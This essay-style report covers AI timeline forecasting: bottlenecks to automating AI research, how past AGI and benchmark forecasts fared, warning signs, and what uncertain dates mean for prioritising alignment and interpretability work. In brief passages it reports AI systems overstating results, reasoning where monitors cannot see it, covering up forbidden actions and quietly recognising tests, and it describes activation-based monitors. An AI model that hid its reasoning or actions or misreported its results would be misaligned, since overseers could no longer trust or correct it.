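The bottleneck economists raise most often is experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the strictest version of this view is now wrong, because Anthropic's progress accelerated even though its computing power did not grow any faster. In the harmonic-mean example, unlimited labour can at most double software progress, but an overall speed-up of 1.7 already requires software to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, which is above that limit. Davidson still finds it plausible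 that computing power will become the limit a little later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.

Judgement could be the next limit. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software projects that would take a person months, when a program can check the result. The research in Kirgis's study had no such check, and the agents failed at it. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its coding, companies may get much more code and many more experiments without many more good ideas.

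The speedup is also limited because someone has to review the work. If a tenth of a researcher's job still takes as long as it used to, AI can make that researcher at most ten times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report is possible only if less than a twelfth of the original work still runs at human speed. When models overstate their results, as Epoch's did, it is harder for people to spend less time checking.

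Davidson moved strongly towards expecting an earlier date for full automation of AI research. He moved only moderately towards expecting runaway progress afterwards, and is still unsure whether it would happen. Even without it, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

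## Why the date is hard to predict, and how past forecasts fared

Every prediction of general AI whose date has passed was too early. Recent forecasts of smaller steps have mostly been too late, many of them by years. So past errors give no simple rule for correcting a new forecast.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for predictions that gave a range.

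Predictions often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make the subject seem important and far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

Another theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data with 65 predictions, also shows almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

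A spreadsheet error produced the study's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, where "expert authority" was one option. Some people, including I. J. Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, but Sarma and colleagues still cited the mistaken finding ten years later.

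Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and the groups did differ. The last column of this table comes from AI Impacts:

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
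| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six others since 2000. The 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher does not show which is better informed, because people may choose to work on general AI when they already think it is close. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with striking forecasts are more eager to publish them.

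Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about the same number of years away. If forecasters had been tracking progress towards a fixed date, the predicted wait should have shrunk by a year every year.

### How the researcher surveys aged

Forecasts of particular tasks are easier to score. In the 2016 survey by AI Impacts, researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with what had happened by 2023. Six forecasts were too early and six too late, so the respondents showed no overall bias. Only one error fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

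The 2022 survey did much worse. By 2023, AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than respondents expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so early. AI had done some of the tasks before the survey. For example, an AI system beat a poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

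Alexander suspects that people name a wait that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, whatever the year, such as five to ten years for a fairly hard task. That estimate happened to be right in 2016, but by 2022 some fairly hard tasks were only months away. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if people had always named the same wait.

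Even the 2016 answers look worse now than in 2023. Those respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and it has done so about forty years early. Christian Szegedy came much closer with a forecast that people took for a joke. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, he observed in 2020 that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. He was probably also lucky, because two data points are very weak evidence for a trend.

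### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and those of other groups. Some of the questions concern FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income stated as a yearly sum.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
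|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
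| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more aggressive than most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave AI even odds of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

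The panel's forecast of the time horizon failed fastest. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same rate as METR's older trend. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. Claude Mythos Preview passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two before the survey closed.

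The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium Prize problem to September 2026, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, in November. The researchers surveyed less than two years earlier had predicted the first solution about 28 years too late. The LEAP panel expected it sooner, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its working paper, reports only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, which is an easier feat. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

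Not all forecasters underestimated benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast results for the end of 2025. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on a test of fixing real software faults, and the result was 81%. On a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice their forecast of $16 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

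Company leaders erred the other way, predicting progress slightly too early. Todd reckons it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, counting four of five settled predictions as misses because they were too early. These include a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site selects the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair success rate. Amodei's figure was also not far off for his own company, where AI was writing over 90% of the code by November 2026.

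Anthropic's most important forecast, which it gave the US government in March 2025, is almost due. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI may already meet that standard in mathematics. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it still falls short in AI research, so it will probably not meet the standard in most other fields by Anthropic's date.

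Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now.

### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, have compared its dated predictions with actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

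These percentages can be converted into dates. If real progress runs at a fraction *r* of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario puts *t* months after its publication will happen after *t*/*r* months. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
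|---|---|---|
| As in AI 2027 | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to slow because computing power and staff would grow more slowly. They therefore thought these events would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The single percentage averages predictions that varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On the test of fixing software faults, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in the authors' central model but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, because the published curve contained an error. The overall percentage also rises from about 65% to 75% if the individual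 predictions are averaged instead of the categories.

In February, AI's contribution to AI research was one of the quantities that lagged behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that it was five months ahead of the scenario. This quantity matters most to later events in the scenario, where AI reaches superintelligence by speeding up its own development. A forecast can therefore overestimate progress on average but underestimate it in the most important quantity.

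### Why forecasts go wrong

The event being forecast may change before anyone can score the forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category that April, so the question has no answer. Old predictions can also be read in different ways. When someone predicted that AI would arrive within a hundred years, Armstrong took the midpoint, 50 years, while AI Impacts took the full hundred. On the same cleaned data, Armstrong's approach gives an average date of 2046 and AI Impacts' gives 2067.

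Benchmarks also mislead forecasters by leaving out much of what makes real work slow. Many people have repeated the claim that models do the professional tasks in the GDPval benchmark about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that this counts only the cost of running the model, although somebody still has to specify the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work. In early 2025, when scores on coding tests were climbing quickly, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed they had been 20% faster.

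Companies also tune models for the tests. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered an adapted version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it competed on conversational style. But usefulness has not always lagged behind test scores. Revenue in 2025 grew faster than the forecasters expected, while most test scores were close to their forecasts.

People learn to predict well when they make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala found that AI forecasting met almost none of the conditions under which experts perform well. Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected two mistakes in his reasoning that the LEAP questions had revealed within months. But someone who predicted in 2012 that general AI would arrive in 2035 still has no result to learn from.

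Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to predicting when general AI will arrive. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Forecasters beat a simple statistical rule on both the AI questions and the others, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this extends to unusual ones.

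Some steps may also need a new idea, whose arrival is much harder to predict than the results of steady work. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly predict. AI proved it 14 years later, after computing power and benchmark scores had grown fairly regularly for a long time. If steady growth can produce such ideas, forecasts based on trends are more trustworthy than Armstrong and Sotala thought, at least in fields where someone can check the answer.

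Forecasters who extend trends have to choose a growth rate, and a small error in it soon becomes a large one. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new one continued. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) plans on a time horizon that doubles every four months, and distrusts the data from before 2024 because very short tasks are hard to time. Starting from a horizon of one hour, that rate soon leaves the seven-month trend far behind:

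| Time from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 64 hours | 6 |
| 5 years | 380 hours | 33,000 hours | 86 |

Todd also misread low benchmark scores. When a model goes from 2% to 4%, its score has doubled, so on the same trend a model at 10% should next reach about 20%. Todd had expected something closer to 12%.

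Companies keep private much of the evidence that would settle the growth rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had yet done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, but they could not rule one out. Anthropic's redactions left METR's readers with a similar problem.

Old data can also distort a forecast. The revenue question in the 2025 survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly because the latest number for OpenAI was four months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one. Most of the remaining error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

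Finally, forecasts can change what people do. Gordon Moore's observation that chips improve at a regular rate became a target for the whole industry, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of general AI can similarly bring it closer by attracting investment. They can also prevent what they predict. If the warning by Lifland and colleagues persuaded governments to stop AI development next month, SAR would not arrive in 2027. Their forecast would look wrong, but it would not really have failed, because they had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

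### Whether a clear warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people waiting for an unmistakable sign that general AI is close will not get one. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. When a fire alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects many signs that general AI is approaching, but none that gives people this shared knowledge.

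In the past two years, AI did several things that most experts had thought were decades away. Opinions changed but did not converge. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, before most of the mathematical proofs, 15% of LEAP participants raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the US government still opposed a slowdown.

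Sarma and colleagues hope for more from warnings that people define in advance. They suggest that governments decide now which events would make them reconsider their plans, and give two examples:

- AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own.
- AI automates more than half of AI research.

People can agree on a warning sign beforehand and still disagree about whether they have seen it. The first sign has arguably appeared already, but only for projects whose results a program can check, and a sceptic could reply that most real projects have no such check. The second is even more disputable, because there is no agreed way to measure a share of research. Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra likewise disagreed about when the company crossed its own threshold.

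Those who expect gradual progress think the warnings will grow stronger, because AI will transform much of the economy before it matches people at everything, and doubters will find that hard to ignore. But if AI speeds up its own development inside a few companies, general AI could exist before those economic effects appear.

Yudkowsky has been right so far that dramatic progress does not produce agreement. The comparison with the smoke experiment is less convincing, because many forecasters changed their dates in public and researchers have become more willing to call for a slowdown. His claim is also hard to refute, since he can dismiss any sign that leaves some people unconvinced. A better test would be to ask a panel every year whether it expects general AI within five years. If a large majority said yes well before general AI arrived, he would be wrong. LEAP's present question cannot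 settle this, because it is about when panellists will agree that general AI already exists.

### From recent misses to general AI

Recent forecasting errors matter most to people who expected general AI to arrive late because they thought AI would remain poor at mathematics and programming for a long time. That reason no longer holds, so they should forecast an earlier date unless they have another reason to expect a late one. The errors also show that the typical expert has recently underestimated what AI would be able to do in a year or two.

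The forecasting errors are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the forecasts were about nearly the same ability. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the open problems in mathematics all test whether AI can solve problems whose answers someone can check. If one advance in training improved AI's results on all four, forecasters made one large mistake about that advance rather than four separate ones.

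Predicting benchmark scores well does not show that a forecaster is right about general AI. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later. A forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think general AI is decades away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, holds this view because he thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing whole jobs.

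Correcting a long-range date by the size of recent errors does not work either, because the result depends on which error the forecaster uses. Todd expected AI to need about five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it came within three points of that in about one year. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply even odds of AGI by about 2057, a wait of 31 years. Shortening that wait by the same factor would move the date to around 2032. But general AI has to do the untidy work of most jobs as well as mathematics, and forecasts about employment needed no correction, which would leave the date at about 2057. The AI 2027 scenario ran ahead of events, so correcting for its error would make the date later than that.

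The absence of large effects on employment does not show who is right about when general AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it because they think businesses adopt technology slowly, and Todd expected it even though he saw a significant chance of general AI by 2030. Short-range forecasts about work that no program can check would be more useful, because Erdil's view and the view that general AI is close lead to different predictions about such work. If AI could run a months-long project with changing goals and other people involved, that would be stronger evidence against his view than another proof.

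## What a date, or doubt about it, implies for the order of research

Forecasters disagree about when general AI will arrive, but researchers and funders still have to choose which projects come first. A project may be worthless if general AI arrives before the work is finished, but one chosen because it is quick may address the wrong problem. The choice therefore depends on both how much each project would help and how likely it is to be finished in time.

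### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when work on a distant danger does the most good. His main reason to wait is that people know little about a threat that is still far off, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that general AI turns out to be another kind, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

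He also gave four reasons to start early:

- Setting direction: the sooner a field leaves a wrong course, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement: people who train early can use their skills for longer.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has many stages, and each has to wait for the one before.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, on which Soares's model depends. The business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

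Ord concluded that people should build the field and choose its direction first, and leave most specialist research until later. He relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If it is now two years away, his reasoning leads to different advice, because a recruit would have little time to become useful and researchers can already study systems that may closely resemble general AI.

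### Why early dates deserve extra weight

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to prepare for general AI arriving early, even if that is unlikely. The sooner it arrives, the fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each additional person makes more difference.

His model assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 100 to 200 person-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Extra work aimed at an early arrival, compared with extra work aimed at a late one, is worth

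(*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*n*₁/*n*₂) × (*r*₂/*r*₁)

Here 1 stands for an early arrival, within 20 years of 2015, and 2 for a late one, in the 50 years after that. The chance of each is *p*, the relevance of today's work to it is *n*, and the total work that people will have done by then is *r*. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios:

| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
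|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the time of arrival, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done by 2015, late to early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Work aimed at an early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, although an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

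Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. In that case, only the chances of early and late arrival and the work already done matter. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours preparing for a late arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates also vary so much that one person's figures could reverse the answer, so he took the results as weak support for more work on early arrival. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

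People may avoid preparing for general AI to arrive early because they fear looking foolish, which is a bad reason. If early arrival is unlikely, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the preparation was sensible.

### An 18-month project and an eight-year project

Suppose a team in December 2026 can either build a tool for catching misbehaviour in current models, which takes 18 months, or work out why training gives a model the goals it has, which takes eight years. The tool would be ready in June 2028 and the theory in December 2034, and neither would help if general AI arrived before it was ready.

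The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. If that chance rose at a constant rate from zero today, it would reach about 2% by June 2028 and 12% by December 2034. It probably rises more slowly at first, which would slightly improve both projects' chances.

Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the example uses 50%. For later years, the example uses the shape of an older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, which Ord divides by American presidential term in *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Scaling that curve to put half the probability after 2027 leaves about 48% after June 2028 and 19% after December 2034.

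| Forecast | Tool ready in time | Theory ready in time | How many times as helpful the theory must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 98% | 88% | 1.1 |
| AI Futures Project | 48% | 19% | 2.5 |
| Equal weight on each | 73% | 53% | 1.4 |

If the theory would help three times as much as the tool, it is the better choice on either forecast. If it would help twice as much, the theory is better on the LEAP forecast and the tool is better on the AI Futures Project's. In that case, a team that finds the two forecasts equally credible should still choose the theory, because its advantage over the tool if the LEAP forecast is right is larger than its disadvantage if the AI Futures Project's is right.

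Using 35% or 65% instead of 50% changes both chances but not the figure of 2.5, because the method stretches or shrinks the whole later curve. If Kokotajlo now also expects a shorter delay when TED-AI does not arrive in 2027, the theory would have to be more than 2.5 times as helpful.

Three further considerations change the comparison:

- Few people will have finished anything by an early date. If a finished project is worth three times as much when general AI arrives before December 2034, the theory must help about 5.6 times as much as the tool on the AI Futures Project's forecast, but only 1.3 times as much on the experts'.
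- The theory may not work. If it has only even odds of success and the tool is certain to work, every figure in the last column doubles.
- AI may speed up the research. If the theory takes five years instead of eight, its chance of being ready rises from 19% to 28% on the earlier forecast, and it needs to be only 1.7 times as helpful. But AI that speeds up this research may also bring general AI closer.

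Ord did a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives AI a one-in-five chance of transforming the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival.

Toby Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. In *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* (2026), a podcast recorded in July, he still thought it was probably a decade away. A reader of *Broad Timelines* agreed that forecasts should span a wide range but thought most people should still focus on an early arrival.

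### Which deadline matters

The two forecasts in the example are for different events. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI has to be on sale and recognised by most of the LEAP panel, while TED-AI could exist secretly inside one company. That explains some of the gap between the dates, but TED-AI's higher standard of skill should make it arrive later.

Neither event is necessarily the deadline for alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. If a company hands its research over to AI at SAR, an alignment method may have to be ready by then. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027, so even the 18-month tool would probably come too late to help with that decision.

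Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He rejects any plan that needs time beyond 2027, and any that fails if the crucial events come later. A single project can rarely meet both requirements, but a field can fund some projects suited to an early arrival and others suited to a late one. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while AI safety specialists may do too little work that takes five years or more.

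### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team used to pursue mainly the long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

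One reason is that people can now learn less about models' reasoning from what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to such behaviour. Explaining completely how a model works has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have improved faster, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitors, although its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

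These reasons would hold even if general AI were thirty years away, because they concern faults in present models and the difficulty of the old goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had connected the order of research to dates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He bet strongly that researchers would have a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He suggested that if export controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to finish this research before going on to very powerful AI.

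*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, shows what a quicker project can achieve. They trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had taken a situation for a test without saying so.

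The change of priorities may leave the team with readable descriptions of a model but less understanding of how it works. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people who know why an alignment method works can better predict whether it will work on a different kind of system. Without that knowledge, the method may fail without warning. A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible because no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, but still wanted some researchers to pursue the work.

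Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change about a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it spent much of 2024 on a method for splitting a model's activity into separate concepts, without measuring whether this helped with any real task. One reader objected to choosing research by whether it will be useful within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements.

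The old goal of full understanding may also have become easier. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that researchers at the company Goodfire can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls his explanation a working hypothesis. If he is right, full understanding could take much less time than Amodei expected, and Anthropic's team would be moving away from it just as it became more practical.

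Basic research of this kind can also produce useful tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search, but usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. Their work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, so the company has not abandoned the subject, and OpenAI and Goodfire employees are still working on it too. The field therefore loses less than the change at one team might suggest.

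### What an early date does to each position

The alignment-first view calls for slow, basic alignment research and for delaying capability research until that work is done. An early date for general AI makes the alignment research less likely to finish in time, but it strengthens the case for the delay.

Suppose governments could guarantee that general AI would not arrive for eight years. The theory in the example would then certainly be ready in time. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the guarantee would raise the chance of that from 19% to 100%, a gain of 81 percentage points. On the LEAP experts' forecast, in which general AI arrives later, the gain would be 12 points, about a seventh as much.

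Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If general AI is due soon and nobody can delay it, supporters of the alignment-first view are left with short projects on current models and help from AI researchers. Supporters of joint development already recommend both, so the two groups could do much the same research while disagreeing about whether it is enough.

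A late date for general AI makes an immediate pause less valuable and slow research more attractive. Some capability research could still be harmful, because in Soares's model even a small speed-up can leave serial research unfinished decades later.

An early date also helps joint development in one way and hurts it in another. If general AI arrives soon, it is more likely to resemble today's models, so experiments on them are more informative. But developers rely on learning from each generation of systems before building the next, and few generations would remain. A later date gives them more chances to correct mistakes, although more of what they learn now may not apply to the final system.

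Some people oppose holding back capability research because they think the danger is remote, an argument that depends on general AI arriving late. Others oppose it because they want AI's medical benefits soon. Their argument works for any arrival date, since by Bostrom's reasoning people die during a year of delay whenever that year falls. An early date weakens it only if early arrival also leaves the risk higher, for example because alignment research has had less time.

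### Whether the order depends on the date at all

A supporter of the alignment-first view can reply that nobody should build a very capable system before knowing how to align it. This rule about what to build does not depend on any forecast, but following it may require years of delay if such a system is near and no slowdown if it is distant.

Governments could rely less on forecasts by requiring developers to stop at a set level of capability unless they can show that the next system is safe. Recognising that level can be hard, as the dispute over when Anthropic crossed its own threshold shows. Governments would also need inspectors and agreements in place beforehand. Ord warns that if they wait until the uncertainty disappears, only the bluntest and least effective responses will be left.

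If such preparations take two years, governments need to begin when the chance of general AI within two years is too high to ignore. That chance is already over 50% according to the calculation for the AI Futures Project, but about 3% according to a straight line through the LEAP experts' forecast. A 3% chance could justify paying for inspectors who may not be needed for decades, but is a much weaker reason to stop capability research today.

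A campaign for a pause that promises general AI in a particular year could lose support for a later pause if the prediction fails. Ord expects some people to treat the AI 2027 scenario as discredited if 2027 passes without general AI, although it was meant as an illustration. A campaign that argues from a substantial chance of early arrival would be easier to defend if general AI took longer to arrive.
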